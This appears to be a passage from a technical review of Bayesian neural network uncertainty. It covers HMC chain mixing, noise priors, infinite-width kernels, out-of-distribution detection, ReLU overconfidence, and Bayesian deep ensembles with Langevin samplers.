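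There is an indirect test, however. Sheinkman ran HMC ten times on the 20-unit ReLU network from different random starting points and pooled the results. If run $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ at some input, pooling $K$ runs with equal weights gives the variance

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sigma_k^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

Chains stuck in modes with different predictions would have different means, which would make the second term large. If each run had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the ten means had a standard deviation of 0.3, the pooled standard deviation would be about 0.32, and the interval would be roughly three times as wide as that of a single run.

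Pooling the ten runs did not considerably improve error or coverage over a single run, whether the runs were weighted equally or by either of two other methods. Comparing pooled predictions with those from single runs gives a rough R-hat, because the ratio of the pooled variance to the average variance within runs is approximately the square of R-hat. If pooling leaves the intervals outside the training data unchanged, R-hat must be close to 1 there.

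Sheinkman concludes that pooling did not help to explore different modes. I am less sure that there were other modes to find. The ten runs may have reached much the same functions because the posterior contains few others. They could also all have missed other modes. If 90% of random starts led to one mode, all ten runs would end up there 35% of the time.

So stuck chains are an unlikely explanation for the 20-unit network, but the test doesn't cover the larger ones, where the problem was worse. A one-layer network has $3D+1$ weights and biases, which is 61 for 20 units and 6,001 for 2,000. The network with six hidden layers has 2,161. All of them had 1,000 warm-up steps. HMC's worsening fit in deeper ReLU networks also looks like a sampling problem, although a deeper network has a different prior over functions, so its exact posterior could fit worse too. A much better test would run several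 chains on the wide and deep networks and compute R-hat from predictions outside the training range.

### Pooling did help the variational fits

The same procedure widened the intervals when the fits differed. Sheinkman and Wade fitted the 20-unit ReLU network ten times with mean-field inference, again from random starting points, and combined the fits in three ways.

- A deep ensemble of Bayesian networks gives each fit the same weight.
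- Stacking chooses the weights jointly, so that the mixture predicts each training point as well as possible when that point is left out.
- Pseudo-Bayesian model averaging scores each fit separately by its leave-one-out log density and makes its weight proportional to the exponential of that score, after a correction for the score's uncertainty.

On the extrapolation test, equal weights and stacking both improved the intervals. Pseudo-Bayesian averaging had a larger error and captured hardly any uncertainty, because its weights are exponential in each fit's total score. A fit that scores 5 points higher gets about 148 times the weight, so the mixture nearly always reduces to a single fit.

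Sheinkman and Wade also tried a milder test, with inputs from [0, 1], noise of standard deviation 0.05, and 50 test points from a slightly broader range than the 450 training points. Stacking then had slightly better coverage than equal weights. With six hidden layers, stacking again did best on the milder test, but pseudo-Bayesian averaging beat equal weights, whereas equal weights had done better of the two with one layer.

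I wouldn't rely on stacking's small advantage far from the data. Stacking sets its weights from predictions of training points, so it can't usefully rank two fits that agree on those points, however differently they extrapolate. Sheinkman and Wade warn that the leave-one-out estimates may be unreliable in the harder test. In the thesis, Sheinkman did find that among networks fitted by the same method, better leave-one-out scores went with lower errors outside the training range. But low error doesn't guarantee good coverage, as HMC's ReLU networks showed.

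### How far the weight prior lets the function bend

If the chains weren't stuck, the posterior itself may be narrow. The prior is wide at the test inputs. For a one-layer ReLU network with the Gaussian prior of Sheinkman and Wade, the prior variance of the output is $0.75+0.5x^2$, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 at the left end of the test region, $x=-2.8$. The width of the posterior depends on how much of this variance remains once the data have fixed the function between −1.7 and 1.7.

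A one-layer ReLU network is piecewise linear and bends only where a hidden unit has its kink, so beyond the data it continues in a straight line until the next kink. A unit with weight $w$ and bias $b$ has its kink at $-b/w$. Under this prior, only about 6% of kinks fall between −2.8 and −1.7, or 1.2 on average in a network of 20 units. The posterior may well put fewer there, because the network needs kinks inside the training range to fit the target's more than two full waves.

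We can calculate the remaining spread in the limit of infinite width. Suppose the data fixed the function exactly on [−1.7, 1.7], including its slope at the edge. The variance left at $x=-2.8$ comes from the kinks in between and is approximately

$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(wx+b)^2\,;\ -2.8<-b/w<-1.7\big]\approx 0.0125,$$

where the expectation counts only units with a kink in that interval. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.11, a twentieth of its value under the prior. With the thesis's weight prior it is about 0.07. The true function, meanwhile, departs from its own tangent at the edge by about 0.3 over the same distance.

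With real data the spread is larger, because noise leaves the slope at the edge uncertain and the effect of a small slope error on the prediction grows with distance. Even so, a perfect sampler could produce a band that widens only a little here, as the straight-line model in the first section gave a narrow interval around the wrong value. The result with Student-t priors is consistent with this explanation, because those priors have the same scales as the Gaussian ones and also put most of the kinks near the centre of the data.

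I doubt the weight prior alone explains the near-zero coverage. The tangent crosses the true curve partway through the left-hand region, so an exact posterior with the right noise should cover some of the test points. Something else must have made the intervals too narrow or the fitted slope at the edge wrong.

### The prior on the noise

Sheinkman and Wade let the model learn its noise level $\sigma$, with a half-normal prior (the positive half of a Gaussian centred on zero). They write this prior as $|N(0, 0.001)|$ and the actual noise in the data as $N(0, 0.25)$. If the second number in each is a standard deviation, the prior is concentrated on noise levels hundreds of times smaller than the real one. If it is a variance, the mismatch is much milder.

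How far such a prior pulls the estimate down is easy to work out. Let $s$ be the scale of the half-normal prior, and suppose the network fits the true function, so that the residuals at $N$ training points have the size $r$ of the real noise. Apart from a constant, the log posterior of $\sigma$ is

$$-N\log\sigma-\frac{Nr^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{2s^2},$$

and it peaks where $\sigma^4/s^2+N\sigma^2=Nr^2$. The table solves this for the 370 training points of the extrapolation test. Its last column is the total log density that the model would then assign to those points, a rough prediction of its leave-one-out score.

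| 0.001 is a | 0.25 is a | Real noise | Noise in the fitted model | Total log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard deviation | standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.07 | −1,800 |
| variance | variance | 0.50 | 0.41 | −280 |
| variance | standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.23 | −14 |
| standard deviation | variance | 0.50 | 0.10 | −4,400 |

If both numbers are standard deviations, the model estimates the noise as 0.07 when it is really 0.25. In a model whose posterior spread is proportional to the assumed noise, the credible intervals shrink to 27% of their proper width, and their coverage inside the training range falls from 95% to about 41%, even with a perfect sampler. The fitted curve also follows the noise more closely, so its slope at the edge of the range is less reliable when the model is most confident about it. If both numbers are variances, the noise prior is a minor fault, because the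 intervals keep 83% of their width and coverage falls only to about 89%.

The values 0.001 and 0.25 are probably standard deviations. The thesis gives the same two quantities as variances, $10^{-6}$ and 0.0625, which are exactly the squares of 0.001 and 0.25. Sheinkman and Wade also used the software package NumPyro, which defines a normal distribution by its standard deviation, as in NumPyro's *Example* of a Bayesian neural network.

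The reported scores, however, are more consistent with two variances than with two standard deviations. In the thesis, the leave-one-out scores of the eight HMC networks on the 370 points lie between about −900 and −200. The table predicts −280 for two variances, which is within this range, but its prediction for two standard deviations is about twice as negative as the worst reported score. This comparison is not conclusive, because the table ignores errors in the fitted function and the thesis notes reliability warnings for the scores of some models. Still, noise of 0.07 in the model and 0.25 in the data should have produced much worse scores.

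Coverage can't show whether the model's noise was too small if it was measured against noise-free values. In the thesis's depth experiment, the reported coverage of "observations" was never below about 84%, whereas a model with noise of 0.07 would cover only about 41% of observations with noise of 0.25. But the errors in that experiment were all smaller than 0.25, which is impossible on average if the test values contain noise of that size. The errors must therefore refer to the noise-free function, unless the real noise was smaller than stated, and the coverage may refer to it too.

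The released code that defines $\sigma$ and generates the data would show which reading is right. One could then check whether the overconfidence comes from the sampler or the model by computing the infinitely wide network's posterior with matrix algebra, using the same weight prior and a fixed noise level, and comparing its band with HMC's at 2,000 units. If the band were equally narrow, the sampler would not be the cause. Repeating the calculation with the real noise level would show how much of the overconfidence came from the noise prior.

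## Networks whose posterior can be computed exactly

For a few kinds of network, a formula gives the posterior, so no sampler is needed. A bad interval must then come from the model, its prior or its assumed noise.

The simplest kind has fixed hidden weights, and only its output weights are random. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of the hidden units' outputs at $x$, called features, so that $f(x)=\phi(x)^\top w$. If the prior on $w$ is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_p$, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, then the posterior for $w$ is Gaussian too. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, derive the variance of $f(x)$:

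$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)\mid D]=\phi(x)^\top A^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad A=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top+\Sigma_p^{-1}$$

The matrix $A^{-1}$ is the posterior covariance of the output weights. It is the same for every test input, so the features alone determine how the interval changes with distance from the data.

The smallest possible model is $f(x)=wx$, here with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.01. If the squares of the training inputs sum to 10, which is roughly the sum for 30 points spread evenly between −1 and 1, then $A=10/0.01+1=1001$. The standard deviation of $f(x)$ is $|x|/\sqrt{1001}$, or about 0.03 at $x=1$ and 0.32 at $x=10$. The interval is ten times as wide at $x=10$ as at $x=1$, but it can still miss a curved function, for the same reason as the line fitted to $x^2$ in the first section.

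### How the activation function sets the growth

Beyond the last kink of a ReLU network, every feature has the form $a+bx$, so the variance is quadratic in $x$ and the standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance. Sigmoid and tanh features approach fixed values, so the variance levels off. In networks with a finite number of local bumps, such as $\exp(-x^2/2)$, all features go to zero far away, and so does the variance, unless the model also has a random constant term.

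The table gives the standard deviation of $f(x)$ for three models with one feature each. In each model, the squared feature values at the training inputs sum to 10, so $w$ has the same posterior standard deviation as in $f(x)=wx$.

| Feature | $x=1$ | $x=10$ | $x=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\max(0,x)$ | 0.032 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| tanh, $\tanh(x)$ | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Bump, $\exp(-x^2/2)$ | 0.019 | $6\times10^{-24}$ | practically 0 |

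Vanishing variance affects the relevance vector machine, a sparse Bayesian regression method that people have used in practice. In *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005) found that its uncertainty gets smaller farther from the training cases. They augmented the model to fix this.

Uncertainty that stays constant far from the data can also be too low. If the training data already reach the flat part of a tanh unit, they determine that unit's contribution at all inputs farther out. The interval may then be no wider at $x=100$ than at the edge of the data.

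### Infinitely many hidden units

The other solvable kind of network has random weights in every layer and infinitely wide hidden layers. Its output is a sum of $H$ independent terms, each with variance proportional to $1/H$. By the central limit theorem, the sum becomes Gaussian as $H$ grows. This gives the Gaussian process that served as a reference in the gap experiments. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ is the prior covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, and one can compute it layer by layer:

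$$k_0(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\frac{x^\top x'}{d},\qquad k_l(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(g(x))\,h(g(x'))\big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $h$ is the activation function, $\sigma_b^2$ is the prior variance of the biases, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the prior variance of the weights before division by the layer's width. The expectation is over functions $g$ drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel $k_{l-1}$, and it has a closed form for ReLU units.

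Let $K$ hold the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and let $k_*$ hold those between the training inputs and a test input $x_*$. The posterior variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x_*)\mid D]=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the amount by which the data reduce it. The observed targets don't appear in either term, so with fixed hyperparameters ($\sigma_w^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and the noise), two datasets with the same inputs give intervals of the same width, even if the targets lie on a smooth curve in one and jump wildly in the other. If the modeller tunes the hyperparameters to the targets, the targets affect the width, but only through these few numbers, which change the whole band.

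### Which kernels track the data

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, used this limit to ask whether exact inference makes a network uncertain where it has no data. Bayes' rule does not guarantee this, as their thought experiment illustrates. Suppose a model contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out $h$, no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input, however far it is from the data.

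Their positive example is the RBF kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. In the follow-up, D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, write the variance as

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x_*)\mid D]=k(x_*,x_*)-\sum_i\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i)$$

and compare the sum to a kernel density estimate, which places a bump on each training point and adds the bumps to estimate how dense the data are. The uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus the data density. This requires a constant prior variance and a covariance that falls with distance.

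The comparison is loose. The coefficients $\beta_i$ can be negative for the RBF kernel, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they never are. With $\ell=1$, noise-free observations at 0 and 1, and a test input at 2, the coefficient of the observation at 0 is −0.37. The variance still returns to its prior value far from all the data, which is what matters for extrapolation.

They found that some networks have kernels of this type and others do not.

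| Network | Prior variance | Covariance falls with distance | Uncertainty tracks the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine units | nearly constant | yes | yes |
| RBF network (bumps with random centres) | shrinks far from the origin | yes, near the origin | yes, but fades far out |
| erf units (S-shaped, similar to tanh) | nearly constant | no | no |
| ReLU units | grows with distance from the origin | no | no |

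The problem with ReLU is that points equally far from the nearest observation can have different posterior standard deviations. An example is an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, two inputs and $\sigma_w^2=\sigma_b^2=1$ (the values that D'Angelo and Henning used), conditioned on one noise-free observation at (−2, −2) and one at (2, 2). The posterior standard deviation is 0.59 at (0, 0), 0.82 at (4, 4) and 1.31 at (0, 4), although all three points are 2.83 units from the nearest observation. An RBF kernel with length scale 1 gives 1.00 at all three.

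This also reconciles these papers with the gap experiments, where an infinitely wide ReLU network became much more uncertain between two clusters than within them. Here too, the standard deviation rises from 0 at the observations to 0.59 between them. But it is higher still at other points that are no farther from the data, so a threshold on the uncertainty would treat equally unfamiliar inputs differently.

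### What HMC showed for finite networks

D'Angelo and Henning used two small datasets with two-dimensional inputs. One had 20 points from two Gaussian clusters centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). The other had 50 points from two concentric rings, with radii of 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. On the rings, a good detector should give high uncertainty both in the empty centre and between the rings. The RBF kernel and the RBF network did so, unlike the ReLU networks.

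They then ran HMC on finite networks, with five chains of 5,000 iterations and 50 time steps per iteration. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty maps resembled those of the corresponding infinite networks. This suggests that the infinite-width results are relevant to ordinary networks, although the comparison was visual and covered only problems with very few inputs.

The chains moved slowly. At width 100 the step size was 0.0001, so each trajectory lasted 0.005 in simulated time. If every weight had the usual unit mass, a weight that the data do not constrain would drift by about $0.005\times\sqrt{5000}\approx0.35$ over a whole chain. This is well below the prior standard deviation of 1 for a bias, so a single chain could not have covered the posterior. The spread between the five chains may have made up for this, and the resemblance to an exact calculation is better evidence of how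 well they sampled the posterior than the chain settings are.

The prior on the weights mattered as much as the activation function. In a regression with one input, D'Angelo and Henning compared a prior variance of $\sigma_w^2$ divided by the layer's width with one of plain $\sigma_w^2$. Both networks fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed vastly. For a single hidden layer of 100 units, the difference arises because omitting the division multiplies the output's prior variance by 100, apart from the bias term, and the data reduce that variance only slightly at distant inputs.

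One could instead choose the weight prior so that the network approximates a Gaussian process with the desired behaviour. Available methods do this only within a region that the user specifies beforehand. In an example with 3,000 tanh units, the network matched the Gaussian process inside that region but not outside it. The user would therefore have to know in advance where unfamiliar inputs will lie to get the right uncertainty there.

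### Objections to judging a posterior by data density

An interval can be narrow far from the data and still be right. D'Angelo and Henning fitted 35 noisy points, covering about two periods of a sine wave, once with an RBF kernel and once with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029) and a higher marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the training targets averaged over the prior. Its intervals stayed narrow far outside the data, which was justified because the function was periodic, but such intervals would be useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that good generalisation and good detection can conflict, because prior knowledge that helps prediction also removes functions that would have disagreed away from the data.

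Their results on images also weaken the case for kernels that track density. They trained exact Gaussian processes to separate two handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images and labels of −1 and 1, and used the posterior standard deviation to detect images of anything else. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random test image of the two digits, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The infinitely wide ReLU network scored 0.884 on other digits and 0.995 on pictures of clothing. RBF kernels, which track density, did not consistently do better, scoring between 0.849 and 0.892 on digits and between 0.893 and 0.990 on clothing across three length scales.

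D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to the 784 dimensions of the images. With a short length scale, many test digits lie too far from any training image and look unfamiliar, while a long one puts some clothing inside the region of low uncertainty. The ReLU network also failed on individual images despite its high average scores. One test digit had a much higher uncertainty than one of the clothing images, and the points of lowest uncertainty in two-dimensional slices through image space hardly looked like digits.

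A more recent, narrower comparison favours Bayesian networks. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on at most 5,000 images of digits (MNIST) or everyday objects (CIFAR-10). Bayesian detection scores outperformed the corresponding scores from ordinary networks. This doesn't contradict Henning and colleagues, who doubted that exact inference guarantees detection, because a posterior can be a better detector than a single trained network even if its uncertainty doesn't follow the data density.

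### Classifiers far from the data

Quadratic growth of the variance affects classification differently. A binary classifier turns its output into a probability with the logistic function $s(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that the output of a single ReLU network eventually rises or falls linearly along almost any straight path away from the origin, so the network's confidence in one class approaches 100%.

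Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a Gaussian distribution over a ReLU network's weights prevents overconfidence far from the training data.

1. Approximate the output at $x$ as Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The average probability of class 1 is then close to $s\big(m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\big)$.
2. Multiply the input by a large number $\delta$. Beyond the last kink, $m$ grows like $\delta$ and $v$ grows like $\delta^2$.
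3. The numerator and the denominator therefore grow at the same rate, and their ratio approaches a constant. The confidence stops short of 100%.

The same limit can be explained without the Gaussian approximation. Far enough from the data, almost every sampled network is practically certain of one class or the other, so the averaged probability approaches the share of the posterior in which the output rises along the chosen path. If the slope has a Gaussian posterior whose mean is one standard deviation above zero, this share is 84%. At three standard deviations it is 99.9%, and the classifier's confidence stays at that level as the distance grows.

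More data can make this worse. The posterior standard deviation of a slope typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so a posterior mean that is one standard deviation from zero with 100 training points would be about ten standard deviations from zero with 10,000. Even if the extra points all lie near the origin, they raise the confidence at inputs arbitrarily far away.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker still. If only the last layer's weights are random, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the limiting confidence is at most

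$$s\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. The bound uses the full length of $\mu$ and the smallest variance, whichever way the features point. With 100 weights of mean size 1 and a smallest standard deviation of 0.1, the argument of $s$ is about 160. The bound then differs from 100% only after the 69th decimal place.

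Kristiadi and colleagues tested Laplace approximations, which centre a Gaussian on the trained weights and take its covariance from the curvature of the log posterior there. Their far-away inputs were images of random noise with every pixel value multiplied by 100 or 2,000. On four tasks with two classes, the approximations lowered the average confidence from 98.8–100% to 50.6–67.5%, where 50% is ideal. With ten classes, the ideal is 10%. Applying the approximation to only the last layer's weights lowered the confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 100% to 99.9% on MNIST. Treating the weights in all layers as random, with a covariance that includes some correlations, lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

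These results don't show how an exact posterior would behave. The researchers chose the prior variance after training, partly by rewarding low confidence on noise images. They also proved that confidence far from the training data falls as this variance rises, and returns to that of the ordinary network as the variance goes to zero. Users can therefore lower this confidence by raising the variance, but doing so also makes the classifier less confident on familiar inputs.

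### Adding ReLU features without end

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers trace the remaining confidence to the finite number of features. Beyond the last kink, no new source of uncertainty appears. Suppose instead that ReLU units have kinks spread evenly along the whole positive axis, with independent random output weights. At $x$, every unit with a kink at $c<x$ contributes, and the variance becomes

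$$\sigma^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{\sigma^2x^3}{3}$$

When the variance grows cubically in $\delta$ and the mean grows linearly, the argument of the logistic function shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so the confidence approaches 50%, or $1/C$ with $C$ classes.

The usual ReLU network has quadratic variance even with infinitely many units, because with Gaussian weights and biases most kinks lie near the origin.

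Kristiadi and colleagues add a Gaussian process with this cubic variance to an already trained Bayesian network. Its variance is negligible near the data, so accuracy hardly changes. They tested it on ordinary images by setting each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measuring the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. For MNIST, this share fell from 24.8% to 3.9%. For CIFAR-10, it fell only from 29.8% to 29.6%, or to 24.2% when they used noise images to tune the added variance. That tuning slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. The guarantee of uniform confidence comes from the prior they added, and their choice of growth rate for its variance can't be checked against the training data.

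### Predictive distributions with several peaks

With fixed features or infinite width, the posterior for $f(x)$ is always a single Gaussian. Networks that learn their hidden weights can have posteriors with several modes, and these may or may not give different predictions. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, found a way to examine this exactly. They restrict the hidden weights to a finite list of candidates $\Theta_1,\dots,\Theta_J$ and keep a Gaussian prior on the output weights. Each candidate then has fixed features, so the formulas for Bayesian linear regression give a Gaussian prediction. The full predictive distribution is a mixture of these Gaussians:

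$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\pi_j\,\mathcal N\big(y;\,m_j(x),\,v_j(x)\big),\qquad \pi_j\propto\rho_j\,L(\Theta_j)$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the prior probability of candidate $j$, and $L(\Theta_j)$ is its marginal likelihood, the density of the training targets averaged over the output weights. The observed targets now affect the width because they determine which hidden features receive weight.

The mixture can have several peaks if at least two candidates have similar marginal likelihoods but clearly different predictions. Two Gaussians with equal weights and equal standard deviations form two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Random candidates are unlikely to have similar marginal likelihoods when there are many training points. If one candidate's log density is higher by 0.05 per point, with 200 points it gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other.

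Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 candidates from a Gaussian for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They varied the number of inputs $d$, hidden units $p$ and training points $n$, and counted the candidates with a weight above one in a million. With $d=10$, up to 98% of the candidates passed this threshold in several settings. With larger $d$, the result depended on how $n$ compared with $p$.

- If $p$ is well above $n$, the output weights can fit the data with almost any candidate, so many candidates matter.
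- If $n$ is well above $p$, no candidate fits well, and many are about equally poor.
- If $n$ is close to $p$, often a single candidate outperforms all the others, and the prediction has one peak.

The single peak depended on how they chose the candidates. In a second experiment, they constructed 1,000 candidates with the same high marginal likelihood. One method rotated the matrix of hidden outputs, which preserves the inner products between training points that determine $L$. Another varied the negative values, all of which ReLU turns into zero. The candidates are not just relabelled copies of one another, and they gave distinct predictions despite fitting the training data equally well. Several peaks appeared even with $n=p$. An approximation built around any one candidate would have been overconfident.

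The test inputs came from the same Gaussian distribution as the training inputs, so this wasn't extrapolation in the usual sense. But with 70 training points in 100 dimensions, about 30% of a test input's squared length lies in directions orthogonal to every training input. A test input can therefore be far from the training data in some directions even when it comes from the same distribution.

Fisher and Marzouk point out that a continuous prior could fill the spaces between the peaks and leave one broad peak, but the correct interval would still be wider than that of a single candidate. With the constructed candidates, they found that the predictive variance did not shrink when $n$, $p$ and $d$ grew in proportion, and they ask whether the prior's influence ever fades in such large networks. The result may depend on the targets, whose variance they fix without specifying a function that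 generates them. If the targets were unrelated to the inputs, the network could learn little from more data.

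## Many chains started from trained networks

Fisher and Marzouk had built several sets of hidden weights that fit equally well, so they could show that using only one set gives overconfident predictions. Nobody has a list of such sets for an ordinary network, so practitioners look for them by training the same network several times from random starting weights. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of these trained networks, and a Bayesian deep ensemble also starts a chain at each one.

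In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) proposed this method because chains with ordinary random starts often failed. They ran NUTS on small networks for public regression datasets and counted the chains that predicted better than a linear model. With one hidden layer of two ReLU units, at least 89% did. With three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, none did on either the aerofoil noise or the concrete strength dataset. With tanh units, 67% did on the aerofoil dataset and 38% on the concrete dataset.

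The failed chains got stuck during warm-up. From a poor starting point, NUTS rejected nearly every proposal, so it shortened its time steps. It then accepted proposals again, but the steps were so short that the chain stayed near its starting weights. Most of these chains stalled within 100 steps. They are easy to spot because they predict so badly. Sheinkman and Wade's overconfident HMC networks fitted well inside the training range, so they must have had a different problem.

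### The procedure

1. Train several networks separately from random starting weights, with an ordinary optimiser. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues trained twelve.
2. Start a chain at the weights of each trained network. The prior and the likelihood stay as they were.
3. Run each chain for a short warm-up and discard those samples. Here 100 steps were enough, whereas the best chains with random starts needed 10,000.
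4. Collect samples from every chain, for example 1,000 each, and pool them with equal weights.

As with Sheinkman's pooled HMC runs, the pooled variance includes both the spread within the chains and the differences between their means. A deep ensemble has only the variance between networks, so there is some reason to expect wider intervals from the chains, provided their means stay as far apart as the trained networks were.

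Equal weights can also make the intervals too wide. The exact posterior weights each mode by its probability, while a Bayesian deep ensemble weights it by how often training ends there. In the earlier example with modes at −2 and +2, if the mode at −2 holds only 1% of the posterior but half of the training runs end there, the pooled standard deviation is about 2.0 instead of the correct 0.5. Longer chains don't fix this unless they cross between the modes.

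### Harmless and harmful failures to mix

Most modes of a neural network's posterior are copies of each other, made by swapping hidden units within a layer. Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights also makes a copy, because $\tanh(-a)=-\tanh(a)$. In a network with two hidden layers of 16 tanh units, every solution therefore has $(16!\cdot 2^{16})^2$, or about $2\times10^{36}$, copies. All of them give the same predictions at every input, however far from the training data, so a chain can visit only one without affecting its predictions.

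Rügamer derives the posterior in the limit of unlimited data for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and exactly as many units as the true function needs. This posterior is an equal mixture of all reorderings of the true weights. The weights still have a large variance, but the variance of $f(x)$ is zero.

If the network has more units than it needs, it also has a continuous family of equivalent solutions. Suppose one unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 2, so it contributes $4\max(0,x)$. Two units can produce the same function if one has both weights equal to 1 and the other has both equal to $\sqrt3$, since they contribute $\max(0,x)$ and $3\max(0,x)$. The squared weights sum to 8 in both cases, so a Gaussian prior assigns both versions the same density. Missing some of these solutions doesn't reduce the predictive spread either.

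Rügamer's result that the predictive variance vanishes assumes that the data have determined the function. The data usually don't determine it far from the training points, so two modes can fit the data equally well without being copies of each other.

A network with one hidden unit is enough to show this. Let $f(x)=c+v\max(0,ax+b)$, and take 20 training points evenly spread along the line $y=x$ between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The network can fit them in two ways:

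- If $a$ is positive, the function is flat up to a kink on the left of the data and rises from there on. At $x=4$, it predicts about 4.
- If $a$ is negative, the function rises until a kink on the right of the data and is flat afterwards. At $x=4$, it can predict anything from about 1 to about 4, depending on where the kink is.

To get from one solution to the other, a chain has to pass through $a=0$, where the function is constant. The best constant fits the data worse by about 92 units of log density, so in practice the chain never crosses. A chain that starts with a positive $a$ predicts held-out points between 0 and 1 as well as possible, but at $x=4$ its samples leave out all predicted values well below 4.

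A second hidden unit lets the chain get around the barrier. The chain can build up one solution with the new unit while shrinking the old unit's outgoing weight, keeping the function on the line $y=x$ at the data throughout. Larger networks therefore have many more copies of each solution but may have fewer barriers between different functions.

### Variance within and between chains

Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues measured where randomly started chains get stuck in a network with six hidden layers of eight tanh units. In the first layer, the weights of different chains stayed in separate clusters. The variance within each chain grew in the deeper layers and fell again in the output layer. They conjecture that the inputs constrain the first layer, while units in deeper layers can change roles more freely. If so, the number of chains needed doesn't grow with the total number of modes. *Microcanonical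 Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same pattern with a different sampler.

These variances concern weights, so they can be large even when the separation between chains is harmless. A layer of eight tanh units alone has about 10 million arrangements of its weights that compute the same function. But in the 2024 experiments, the chains' functions did differ. In smaller networks with good coverage, the chains settled at different log-likelihoods on held-out data, often with much more variance between chains than within them.

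R-hat on weights is also misleading because the variance grows in the deeper layers. R-hat divides by the variance within chains, so it falls there. Its average over all weights can then look acceptable even though the chains never mixed in the first layer.

### Samplers that need less computation

NUTS takes most of the computing time in a Bayesian deep ensemble. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues kept the trained starting points but replaced NUTS with microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo, a sampler in which the weights move at constant speed and only their direction $u$ changes:

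$$dw=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla\log p(w\mid D)}{d-1}\,dt+\eta\,dB\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights. The gradient turns the path towards more probable weights, and the random term $dB$, with strength $\eta$, keeps the path from following a fixed course. The factor $I-uu^\top$ removes any change along $u$, so the speed stays constant.

The sampler has no acceptance step. In a large network, an acceptance step slows the sampler because the step size has to shrink as the number of weights grows. The researchers instead monitor the error in the energy and keep the steps small enough to limit it, which leaves some bias. They allow a larger error early in the warm-up so that the chain explores more, then tighten the limit. They still rely on the different starting points to find separate modes.

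Each chain takes 60,000 steps with two gradient calculations per step, for a total of 120,000 gradient calculations. NUTS used up to about 1.1 million to produce 1,000 samples. The tuning changes were essential because 78% to 86% of chains failed numerically with the original sampler, and none failed after the changes.

These gradients all use the whole dataset. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) used small batches instead and let the resulting noise replace the random term. They proved that in the limit of small steps, this leaves the posterior unchanged if the noise is equally strong in all directions and distorts it otherwise. Batch noise in neural networks usually varies with direction, so they rescaled each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise.

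They measured the distortion on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with known variances, using noise stronger than the gradient. For a Gaussian, their bias measure can be converted into an error in the estimated variance. With unequal, correlated noise, the bias of 0.502 means the variances were typically wrong by about 100%. Rescaling reduced this to about 33%, compared with 1.4% for exact gradients. Errors in a real network may be smaller or larger, but any such error changes the width of the intervals.

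In another test, a single chain moved between 25 modes arranged in a grid. This is weak evidence about whether chains get stuck, because the density between neighbouring modes was only about one log unit below the peaks. The drop was 21.5 units in the two-mode example and 92 in the network with one hidden unit.

Large networks needed a further safeguard, so the sampler undoes any step whose energy error is unusually large and adjusts the step size as it runs. Without this check, the accuracy of an image classifier with ten classes fell from about 91% to 10%, which is chance.

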